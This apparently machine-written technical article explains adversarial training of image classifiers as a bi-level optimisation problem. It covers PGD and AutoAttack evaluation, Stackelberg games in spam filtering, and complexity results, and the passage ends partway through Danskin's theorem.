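# Bi-level optimisation in adversarial training and the weighted losses that approximate it

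## Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a way to make a classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, keep giving the right answer when an attacker slightly alters its inputs. The developer first searches for small changes to the labelled training images that push the network towards a mistake, then fits the network to the altered images instead of the originals used in ordinary training. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) still counts the method among the most effective defences, but notes that the resulting networks tend to classify unaltered images less accurately than ordinary ones.

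Adversarial training is a bi-level optimisation problem, in which the defender chooses the network's parameters and the attacker then chooses the most damaging change to the input, given those parameters. Practitioners seldom solve the problem in that form. Many instead minimise a weighted sum of two training losses, one for errors on ordinary inputs and one for susceptibility to attack, and the weight has a large effect on the resulting network.

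### Classifiers, losses and natural accuracy

Much of the experimental work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat, horse and truck. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it amounts to a vector $x$ of $d = 3{,}072$ numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A classifier with parameters $\theta$ turns $x$ into $K$ scores, one per class, known as logits: $z = f_\theta(x)$. Its prediction is the class with the largest logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

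$$\hat y_\theta(x) = \arg\max_k z_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The 0-1 loss is 1 if the prediction differs from the true label $y$ and 0 if it matches. Its average over a set of inputs is the classification error. Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly, which is one minus that error:

$$A_{\text{nat}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf 1\left[\hat y_\theta(x_i) = y_i\right].$$

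Gradient-based training needs a smoother quantity, and the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class:

$$\mathrm{CE}(z, y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability vectors $p$ and $q$ with each other, so it needs no label:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

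The divergence between $p$ and $q$ is zero when the two vectors are equal and positive otherwise. In adversarial training, $p$ is often the prediction on the original image and $q$ the prediction on the altered one.

Suppose a three-class network assigns the logits (2, 1, 0) to an image of the first class. The softmax probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the prediction is correct, and the cross-entropy is 0.41. An attacker alters the image so that the logits become (1.4, 1.6, 0). The cross-entropy rises to 0.90, and the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is 0.15. Both are moderate changes, but the second class now has the highest probability, so the 0-1 loss rises from 0 to 1.

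### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, within agreed limits, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The limits form the perturbation set. The most common one allows every number in the image to move by at most a radius $\varepsilon$, provided the result is still a valid image:

$$\mathcal S_\varepsilon(x) = \left\{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,\; x + \delta \in [0,1]^d\right\}.$$

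The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute change to any single number. On CIFAR-10 the standard radius is 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. The label should stay the same because a change this small should not affect what the image appears to show.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the worst allowed perturbation:

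$$A_{\text{rob}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\delta \in \mathcal S_\varepsilon(x_i)} \mathbf 1\left[\hat y_\theta(x_i + \delta) = y_i\right].$$

The minimum is 1 only if every allowed perturbation leaves the prediction correct. Because $\delta = 0$ is always allowed, robust accuracy cannot exceed natural accuracy.

A linear classifier gives some idea of how such small changes can do so much harm. Let the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog" be $w \cdot x$, and let the attacker move every colour value by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers that score. The score then falls by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. If the 3,072 coefficients have an average magnitude of only 0.01, a radius of 8/255 lowers the score by about 0.96, even though each value contributes only about 0.0003 on average. Deep networks are not linear, but they also add up thousands of small contributions.

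*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) compares two copies of ResNet-18, a small image network, under a strong gradient-based attack at several radii. One copy had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training at 8/255.

| Radius of the attack | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 94.36% | 84.59% |
| 1/255 | 49.09% | 81.10% |
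| 2/255 | 4.86% | 77.72% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 68.88% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 49.12% |

A perturbation of 1/255 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy by nearly half, and at half the standard budget its accuracy fell to zero. The adversarially trained copy had almost ten points lower natural accuracy but was still 49% accurate at the full budget.

### Finding the perturbation: projected gradient descent

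No practical method finds the exact worst perturbation for a network of this size. The standard approximate search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image to increase the loss while keeping the parameters $\theta$ fixed. The name comes from optimisation, and the procedure can be read as descent on the negative loss.

PGD begins at a random point $\delta^0$ in the perturbation set. The loss surface around an image has many separate peaks, and a random start keeps the search from always climbing the same one. The attacker then computes the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the input, which gives for each of the 3,072 values the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. PGD discards the sizes of these derivatives and keeps their signs, so every value moves by the same step $\eta$. When the limit applies to each value separately, this is the move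 that raises the loss fastest to a first approximation. Finally a projection $\Pi$ brings back inside the set any value that has left it. One iteration is

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal S_\varepsilon(x)}\left(\delta^t + \eta \,\operatorname{sign} \nabla_\delta\, \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^t),\, y\big)\right).$$

For this perturbation set, the projection just clips each value. For example, consider a colour value of 120 with a radius of 8, a step of 2 and a random start of +3, all on the 0 to 255 scale. If the derivative stays positive, the perturbation goes to +5, +7 and then +9, which the projection clips to +8. If the derivative then changes sign, the next value is +6. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image.

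### Training on the perturbed inputs

Adversarial training in its present form goes back to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Researchers before them had already trained networks on FGSM examples. Mądry and colleagues instead began from a statement of what a robust network should achieve, a low average loss under the worst perturbation in a specified set, and derived the training procedure from it. Their loop runs as follows:

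1. Draw a small batch of labelled images.
2. For each image, run PGD from a fresh random start against the network as it currently stands.
3. Replace the images with their perturbed versions and keep the original labels.
4. Compute the cross-entropy on the perturbed batch and change the parameters by one step of ordinary gradient descent.
5. Repeat with the next batch.

The perturbations must be recomputed each time, because every parameter update changes which ones are effective. One PGD run per image is enough, since the image gets another random start on the next pass through the data. The second step takes most of the computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a regular one.

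For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a widened residual network and seven PGD steps of size 2 within a radius of 8, on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The trained network classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD, so the weakest of these attacks gave a robust accuracy about ten points higher than the strongest.

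The strength of the attack matters during training too. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with FGSM at this radius, the networks learned to handle the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces but showed no robustness to PGD. Network size also mattered. Small networks that they trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class.

### Why an attack gives only an upper estimate

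Robust accuracy accounts for every perturbation in the set, but an attack tries only a few of them. An input is not robust if the attack finds a perturbation that causes an error, but a failed attack does not prove that the input is robust, because it may have missed such a perturbation. Accuracy under an attack is therefore always at least as high as the true robust accuracy on the same test set, and a better attack can only lower it.

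Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust PGD. Starting from 100,000 random points around each of several images, they found peaks that were far apart but had very similar loss values, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own networks. However, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that PGD is unreliable as a general test of other defences. One fault is the fixed step size, which must be chosen well for each network. Another is the cross-entropy loss. If a network is extremely confident, $p_y$ is so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all logits by a large constant produces this effect without changing any predictions.

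Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy, a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD on a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's output scores and no gradients.

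The scale-free loss is the difference of logits ratio. In its basic, untargeted form it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(z,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $\pi$ ranks the logits from largest to smallest. A common factor in the logits cancels out of the fraction. AutoAttack counts an input as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks with no random component. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all cases but one, where the difference was 0.03 points. In 13 cases the drop exceeded ten points. One CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the targeted one. The robust accuracy of a network from Mądry and colleagues, with 87.14% natural accuracy, fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

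AutoAttack can also miss adversarial perturbations, so the robust accuracy it measures is an upper bound. A mathematical proof can give a lower bound, and in rare cases the two nearly meet. For one network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein cite a proven lower bound of 93.32%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, no proven lower bound comes close to the best accuracy measured with attacks. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for adversarial robustness, uses AutoAttack as its standard test and also accepts attacks that researchers design against a particular defence.

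### The best results on CIFAR-10

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 98 CIFAR-10 networks that RobustBench lists for the 8/255 budget. The most robust has an AutoAttack accuracy of 75.28% and a natural accuracy of 93.6%. The 98 networks average 53.44% robust accuracy and 87.49% natural accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier has a natural accuracy of 99.5%.

The record dates from 2024 and combines a trained network with a later modification. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the network using a weighted loss called TRADES and 300 million synthetic images, reaching 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% natural accuracy. Without further training, Amini and colleagues then added an operator that replaces any internal feature close to its average value with that average, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. The operator also hides gradients from the attack,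 a common cause of inflated robustness figures. To check for this, Amini and colleagues built an attack that accounts for the operator and tried it on a ResNet-18, where it reduced the operator's gain from 2.33 points to 2.00. They did not report the same check on the record network, so the point and a half that the operator adds there is less certain than the original 73.71%. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a survey from October 2026, still lists the original 74% network as the state of the art.

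A perfect score is probably out of reach under these rules. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to their training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with just over $10^{21}$ for their own best network. In a small study with human participants, they also found that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels. The assumption that a change of 8/255 leaves the label intact is false for those images, so a network that disagrees with the label is not clearly wrong.

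Much of the research on training losses uses far smaller networks, whose results should not be compared with 75%. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that a ResNet-18 trained with a low-compute method reaches 50.45% under AutoAttack at the same radius. An older result of around 50% on a network of that size is therefore still close to what current low-compute methods achieve, provided it was measured with AutoAttack rather than a short run of PGD.

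## Why maximising robust accuracy is a two-level problem

The formula for robust accuracy contains a minimum over perturbations, and the perturbation that attains it depends on the network's parameters. Comparing two candidate networks therefore requires a separate search for the worst perturbations to each, so a developer cannot maximise robust accuracy by fixing a set of perturbed images and finding the network that handles them best. An optimisation problem that contains another in this way is called a bi-level optimisation problem, or bi-level programme.

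### The general form

Let the defender choose $\theta$ to keep a loss $f$ low, and let the attacker choose $\delta$ from a permitted set $\mathcal S$ to make a gain $g$ high. The bi-level programme is

$$\min_\theta\; f\big(\theta, \delta^*(\theta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta^*(\theta) \in \arg\max_{\delta \in \mathcal S}\, g(\theta, \delta).$$

The defender's choice is the upper level and the attacker's is the lower level. The defender can influence $\delta$ only through $\theta$. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025) gives an example of the same structure outside machine learning, in which a government sets an incentive for using less fertiliser, knowing that farmers will then choose the amount that suits them best. Many authors write the lower level as a minimisation, which only changes the sign of $g$.

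The best result the attacker can reach against given parameters is the value function:

$$V(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal S}\, g(\theta, \delta).$$

For robust accuracy, $\delta$ is a list of perturbations, one per image, and both players care about the classification error. The defender solves

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf 1\left[\hat y_\theta\big(x_i + \delta_i^*(\theta)\big) \ne y_i\right], \qquad \delta_i^*(\theta) \in \arg\max_{\delta \in \mathcal S_\varepsilon(x_i)} \mathbf 1\left[\hat y_\theta(x_i + \delta) \ne y_i\right].$$

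The attacker can treat each image separately, because perturbing one image does not affect the others. The share of images that the attacker can make the model misclassify is $V(\theta) = 1 - A_{\text{rob}}(\theta)$, so maximising robust accuracy is the same as minimising $V$.

### An example with one threshold

Suppose each input is a number and the classifier's only parameter is a threshold $t$. It predicts "positive" for inputs above $t$ and "negative" otherwise. The data are two negatives, at 0.0 and 0.4, and two positives, at 0.6 and 1.0. The attacker may move each point by up to $\varepsilon = 0.15$.

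The points at 0.0 and 1.0 are out of danger for any threshold near the middle, so the outcome depends on the other two.

| Threshold $t$ | Perturbations that make the negative at 0.4 wrong | Perturbations that make the positive at 0.6 wrong | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | above +0.02 | none | 100% | 75% |
| 0.50 | above +0.10 | −0.10 or lower | 100% | 50% |
| 0.55 | none | −0.05 or lower | 100% | 75% |
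| 0.70 | none | +0.10 or lower | 75% | 75% |

With the threshold halfway between the classes, the obvious choice on unperturbed data, the attacker can push either middle point across. Moving the threshold to 0.55 protects the negative at 0.4 without reducing natural accuracy. No threshold achieves 100% robust accuracy, because protecting the negative at 0.4 requires $t \ge 0.55$ and protecting the positive at 0.6 requires $t < 0.45$. The two points are 0.2 apart, and the attacker can close a gap of up to 0.3 by moving both.

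The attacker's best answers change with $t$, and a defender who ignores this will keep adjusting $t$ to outdated attacks. Suppose $t = 0.5$ and the attacker moves the negative from 0.4 to 0.51. If the defender treats 0.51 as a fixed training point, a threshold of 0.52 classifies it correctly. The attacker then moves the point to 0.53 instead, and robust accuracy is still 50%.

This example is easier than the real problem because the defender can work out the attack in advance. Moving negatives up by 0.15 and positives down by 0.15 is among the attacker's best options at every threshold. With more input features, the defender generally can't do this. Even for a linear classifier, the worst perturbation of a feature reverses direction if its coefficient changes sign during training.

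The example also shows why gradient descent cannot optimise robust accuracy directly. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, robust accuracy is 75% between 0.15 and 0.45 and between 0.55 and 0.85, and 50% elsewhere. Its derivative is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined. Gradient descent starting at $t = 0.5$ would stay there, even though a better threshold lies 0.05 away. Developers therefore train on a smooth surrogate loss.

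### The order of moves

In game theory, a Stackelberg game has a leader, who commits to a choice first, and a follower, who then responds. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, stresses that the follower can use full knowledge of the leader's choice. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower's choice is a best response to the leader's, and the leader has chosen in anticipation of that response. In the robust accuracy problem, the defender is the leader because the attacker can study the finished network.

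In a simultaneous game, neither player sees the other's choice. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by deviating alone. A small example adapted from *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (Gao, Liu and Yu, 2022) shows that the difference can be large. Each entry is the defender's loss, which the attacker wants to be high.

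| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Classifier 2 | 0 | 1 |

If the defender commits first, the attacker can cause a loss of 1 whichever classifier the defender chose. If the attacker commits first, its best choice is attack 2, to which the defender responds with classifier 1, and the loss is 0.5. If they move simultaneously, no pair of fixed choices is stable, because one player can always do better by switching. If they randomise, the defender uses classifier 1 two-thirds of the time, and the expected loss is 0.67 against either attack.

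Gao and colleagues prove that this ordering holds in general when the two players have opposite interests. The defender's loss is never lower when it moves first than in the simultaneous game, and never lower in the simultaneous game than when it moves second. The three losses can be equal, as in the threshold example, where the error is 25% in every case because one attack is among the attacker's best responses at every threshold.

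Committing first is thus the least favourable position for the defender, but it is usually the realistic one for a deployed network. It also makes it easier to guarantee that an equilibrium exists. A single network of fixed size may not be part of any Nash equilibrium, whereas Gao and colleagues show that a Stackelberg equilibrium always exists if the parameters are bounded and the loss is continuous.

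### Opposite losses, different losses and tied answers

When the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss, $g = f$ and the programme becomes a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta f\big(\theta, \delta^*(\theta)\big) = \min_\theta \max_{\delta \in \mathcal S} f(\theta, \delta) = \min_\theta V(\theta).$$

In one special case of bi-level optimisation, the defender only needs to know how much damage the attacker can do, not which perturbation does it. Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues (2023), in *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization*, call this case much simpler than the general one. Maximising robust accuracy is an example by definition. The training objective of Mądry and colleagues is another, because the attacker and defender both use the cross-entropy.

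If the two objectives differ, the problem is fully bi-level. The value function measures the attacker's gain, and minimising it may not help the defender much. For instance, a spammer wants messages delivered, while the email provider wants to block spam without blocking legitimate mail. These aims are only partly opposed. To evaluate a filter, the provider has to predict which messages the spammer would write and then calculate its own loss on them.

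A further complication is that several answers can be equally good for the attacker. When the attacker's and defender's losses are opposite, this doesn't matter, because the defender's loss is the same for each of them. In the threshold example at $t = 0.5$, any upward move of more than 0.10 causes the negative at 0.4 to be misclassified, and each such move adds exactly one error. When the losses are not opposite, tied answers can lead to very different losses for the defender.

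A provider is choosing between two spam filters. The sender can get past filter A with either an advertisement or a malicious link. Both earn the sender the same amount, but the advertisement causes the provider a loss of 1 and the link a loss of 5. Against filter B, the sender has a single best response, which causes a loss of 3. The provider should choose filter A if it expects the sender to break ties in its favour, since the loss would then be 1, and filter B if it expects the worst, since filter A could lead to a loss of 5.

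Writing $\mathcal R(\theta)$ for the set of the attacker's best answers, the two versions are

$$\text{optimistic: } \min_\theta \min_{\delta \in \mathcal R(\theta)} f(\theta, \delta), \qquad \text{pessimistic: } \min_\theta \max_{\delta \in \mathcal R(\theta)} f(\theta, \delta).$$

The pessimistic version seems the natural choice when the follower is hostile, but it is harder to solve. Pujara and Sinha note that under suitable convexity conditions the optimistic version reduces to an ordinary single-level problem, while the pessimistic one is effectively a three-level problem, since one must also find the worst of the follower's tied answers. The pessimistic version also needs stronger assumptions to guarantee that a solution exists.

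### From spam filters to neural networks

Researchers applied these games to spam before images. Gao and colleagues trace the approach to a 2004 paper by Dalvi, Domingos and others, who modelled the contest as a simultaneous game. In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), Brückner and Scheffer kept the simultaneous moves but allowed the players' objectives not to be strictly opposed. They found conditions under which the game has a unique Nash equilibrium.

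Brückner and Scheffer (2011) pointed out in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* that a Nash strategy is safe only if the equilibrium is unique, the opponent also plays it, and the opponent knows nothing about the filter in advance. A sender who can test messages against the filter violates the last condition. In their Stackelberg prediction game, the learner instead commits to a filter first, and the sender then rewrites the messages. The sender weighs the filter's response against a penalty for rewriting, which grows with the squared distance between the old and new messages.

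Their general definition is pessimistic, because the learner minimises the worst loss over all of the sender's best answers. However, their method for solving it requires a convex loss for the sender, which together with the squared distance leaves only one best answer in the space of features that the filter uses.

Brückner and Scheffer tested three versions of the sender's objective on four collections of emails. In one version, the sender's loss was the exact opposite of the learner's. In another, it was a logistic loss, which is high whenever the filter classifies a message as spam, whether or not it is. They trained each filter on 400 of the oldest messages and tested it on later ones, using a score that combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked messages that were spam.

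Both the opposite-loss version and the logistic version did better than ordinary logistic regression. The opposite-loss version was significantly better in 29 comparisons and never significantly worse, while the logistic version won 57 and lost 5. Against each other, the logistic version won 48 to 9. Assuming a purely destructive opponent therefore worked better than ignoring the opponent, but worse than modelling the sender's goals more plausibly. The advantage was small on a collection that covered only a few months, probably because spam had little time to change. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) applies the same framework to linear predictors with squared losses.

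Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) brought the bi-level form to the adversarial training of image networks in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*. The upper level minimises a training loss on the perturbed images, and the lower level minimises a separate attack objective. Setting the attack objective to minus the training loss gives the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues. Because other attack objectives are allowed, Zhang and colleagues could interpret a popular single-step training method as the solution of a simplified lower-level problem and derive an alternative, Fast-BAT. Brückner and Scheffer had written a defence against spam as a bi-level programme eleven years earlier, so Zhang and colleagues' description of their work as the first rigorous connection between adversarial defence and bi-level optimisation is too strong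 as a general claim.

### Pessimistic models of spam and fake reviews

Two recent models do not require the attacker to have a single best answer. In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker sees the finished classifier and, among equally good answers, picks the one that harms the learner most. They do not assume that the attacker's problem is convex. The attacker controls a random generator of word patterns, and the learner trains on real data and the generated examples.

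They used 68,338 emails and about 3.2 million reviews of mobile phones and accessories, some of them fake. For each dataset, they trained on the earliest 2,000 items and tested on later years. The model was generally worse than ordinary logistic regression on emails up to 2001, and did better only in later years. With at least one setting of how much data the attacker generates, it outperformed the 2011 model on emails in every year from 2003 onwards, and matched or outperformed it on reviews from 2007 onwards. However, a developer would have to pick that setting before seeing the future data. Small amounts of generated data worked best, and the results depended heavily on where the optimisation started.

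An attacker with no limits can also produce nonsense. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a meaningless string of letters evades a classifier better than a sensible rewording of a spam email. The paper's model therefore requires each altered message to stay similar to the original, as measured by the angle between the vectors that represent the two texts.

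With the best settings for each year, both the restricted and the unrestricted model beat ordinary logistic regression on every test set. The restricted model did only somewhat better than the unrestricted one, but its performance varied much less across 100 random starting points. The loosest of the three similarity limits gave the worst median results, which supports the view that training against an unrealistically free attacker produces a poor classifier.

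It is less clear that the pessimistic treatment of ties contributed to these gains. Both papers prove that the attacker can have several best answers, but the tied answers in the proofs all give the learner the same loss, and in the 2024 paper they generate identical data. With the logistic losses in the 2025 experiments, whatever lowers the attacker's loss on any single message raises the learner's. The attacker's problem is then the same as in a min-max game, and the optimistic and pessimistic versions coincide. The improvement over earlier models must come from something else, most likely the way the 2025 model limits the attacker's changes.

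## Why the two-level problem is hard to solve

Projected gradient descent (PGD) only approximates the worst perturbation, and results from complexity theory suggest that no fast method can find it exactly for every network. Updating the parameters is also difficult because, when an image has several equally bad perturbations, a gradient step computed from one of them can raise the robust loss.

### Finding the worst perturbation

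Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks, which combine sums and multiplications by constants with the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(x, 0)$. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking linear properties of these networks, such as whether one output stays above another over a range of inputs, is NP-complete. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove that it is also NP-complete to decide whether an adversarial attack exists, meaning a perturbation within a given radius that changes the network's prediction.

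A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. Here the solution is a perturbation, and checking it takes one run of the network. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for all the others. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

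The proof turns a logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a network. Each clause in the puzzle contains up to three true-or-false variables or their negations, and a solution is an assignment that makes at least one item in every clause true. For a puzzle with $n$ variables, Marro and Lombardi build a network with $n$ inputs. The unperturbed input has the value ½ everywhere. In a perturbed input, a value above ½ stands for "true" and any other value for "false". The network puts a perturbed input in class 1 if its assignment solves the puzzle, and puts all other inputs, including the unperturbed one, in class 0.

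For the clauses "a or b" and "not a or not b", the input (0.9, 0.2) encodes a true and b false. This satisfies both clauses, so the network predicts class 1 and the attack succeeds. The input (0.9, 0.9) violates the second clause and stays in class 0. In general, an adversarial example exists exactly when all the clauses can be satisfied together, so a fast exact attack would also solve 3SAT quickly. The size of the radius hardly matters, because the encoding depends only on which side of ½ each value falls.

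ReLU units can carry out this logic because computers store inputs with limited precision. If $\mu$ is the smallest possible gap between two stored values, then

$$\mathrm{step}(x) = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \mu)}{\mu}$$

is 0 for $x \le 0$ and 1 for every larger stored value. Sums of such steps are enough to express "and", "or" and "not".

Guaranteeing an approximate answer can be just as hard. Treating the proof network's outputs of 0 and 1 as logits gives a cross-entropy of 1.31 for perturbations that solve the puzzle and 0.31 for all others. An attack guaranteed to come within 0.9 of the highest cross-entropy would therefore have to find a solution whenever one exists.

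These hardness results are worst-case results about networks designed to encode puzzles. Unless P equals NP, they rule out an efficient attack that is exact on every ReLU network, but they do not show that networks trained on photographs are hard to attack. Proving that no perturbation works is coNP-complete, which is one reason developers often compute provable bounds instead of exact answers.

### Finding robust parameters

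The defender's problem adds another layer. An attacker asks whether there exists a perturbation that changes the prediction. A defender asks whether there exist parameters such that, for all perturbations, the prediction stays the same:

$$\exists\, \theta \;\; \forall\, \delta \in \mathcal S_\varepsilon(x): \quad \hat y_\theta(x + \delta) = \hat y_\theta(x).$$

Checking a proposed $\theta$ is no longer quick, because it requires ruling out every perturbation. The class $\Sigma_2^P$ consists of problems that ask whether there is an $x$ such that a condition holds for every $y$, where the condition is easy to check once $x$ and $y$ are fixed. Equivalently, it contains the problems that would be in NP if a device could solve any NP problem instantly. Marro and Lombardi prove that finding robust parameters for a ReLU network is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, even when the network has to be robust on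 only one input.

The proof extends the puzzle network to a formula with two groups of variables. The network's parameters encode the first group and the perturbed input encodes the second. As before, the network predicts class 0 at the unperturbed input and class 1 wherever the combined assignment makes the formula true. The parameters are therefore robust exactly when no assignment of the second group makes the formula true. Stockmeyer showed in 1976 that deciding whether the first group has an assignment that keeps the formula false for every assignment of the second is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete.

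The defender's problem is strictly harder than the attacker's only if $\Sigma_2^P$ is larger than NP. Researchers widely believe this, but it is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. Marro and Lombardi suggest that the gap helps explain why attackers keep breaking published defences. They point out that "there exists, for all" formulas are much harder to solve in practice than plain 3SAT. The explanation is plausible, but the theorem does not establish it. Many of those defences failed for the simpler reason that their developers had tested them with weak attacks.

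The theorem also depends on a restriction that is easy to overlook. In an ordinary network, a developer can get perfect robustness by setting the last layer's weights to zero, since the prediction then never changes. The proof blocks this by allowing only certain parameter values, in this case zeros and ones that stand for truth values. In a realistic problem, the requirement that the network also be accurate would have to play that role. (The printed theorem says that *if* the parameters are valid then they are robust, which any invalid choice satisfies. The proof uses the intended condition, that they are both valid and robust.)

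Defences that act when the network is in use can reverse the imbalance. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack runs an exact attack around each incoming input and rejects the input if any point within $\varepsilon$ has a different prediction. If an attacker changes the prediction by moving an image $x$ to a point $x'$ at most $\varepsilon$ away, the defence rejects $x'$ because $x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of it and has a different prediction. To succeed, the attacker must use a larger perturbation and find a point where the whole neighbourhood has the same wrong prediction, which is a $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problem. However, the defender must solve an NP-hard problem for every input, and the defence also rejects legitimate inputs close to a decision boundary.

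### Learning from examples

The classifier must be robust on new inputs as well as the given ones. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, studied when a learner can achieve this in polynomial time. Their classifiers output the sign of a polynomial in $n$ features. The learner receives examples for which some classifier of this kind makes no errors at radius $\varepsilon$, and it must return a classifier of the same kind with low error at radius $\varepsilon/\rho$. The factor $\rho \ge 1$ measures how much robustness the learner gives up to run in polynomial time, and $\rho = 1$ means that it gives up none.

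For linear classifiers, Awasthi and colleagues achieve $\rho = 1$. The linear case is easy because the worst perturbation has a formula, and an example with label $y = \pm 1$ stays correct if

$$y\,(w \cdot x + b) > \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|.$$

This is a convex condition on the weights, and the lower level disappears.

A polynomial of degree two contains products such as $x_1 x_2$, so the best direction in which to move one feature depends on where the attacker moves the others. For degree-two polynomials, Awasthi and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm in which $\rho$ grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$. They also prove that the problem is computationally hard if $\rho$ grows more slowly than a certain power of $\log n$. If the learner may not give up any radius, even reaching a constant error rate below one quarter is hard. Without an attacker, polynomial-time algorithms exist for every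 fixed degree, so the difficulty in this family comes entirely from the attacker. These hardness results do not rule out a fast learner that returns another type of classifier.

Gourdeau and colleagues (2019) studied the number of examples needed as well as the computing time. Their inputs are strings of $n$ bits, and the attacker flips some of the bits. If the data can follow any distribution, a polynomial number of examples is not enough to learn any non-trivial class of functions robustly, even when the attacker may flip only one bit. Robust learning is possible for some classes when the distribution is known. Under the uniform distribution, a learner can robustly learn simple "and" rules against an attacker who flips on the order of $\log n$ bits, but not if the number of flips allowed grows faster than that.

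Gourdeau and colleagues judge a prediction by the true label of the altered string, whereas adversarial training keeps the label of the original image. Their impossibility result relies on altered strings that the learner may never have seen and whose labels it cannot infer. It does not apply directly to small changes in photographs, where the label is supposed to stay the same.

### Danskin's theorem

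Adversarial training updates the parameters using the gradient of the loss at the perturbation PGD finds. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives the usual justification, which is Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s.

The theorem concerns the slope of the value function $V(\theta)$, with the training loss on one image as the attacker's gain $g$. It assumes that $\mathcal S$ is closed and bounded, that $g$ is continuous, and that the gradient of $g$ with respect to $\theta$ exists and is continuous in both arguments. Then $V$ has a slope in every direction $h$, given by

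$$V'(\theta; h) = \lim_{t \to 0^+} \frac{V(\theta + t h) - V(\theta)}{t} = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal R(\theta)} h \cdot \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta),$$

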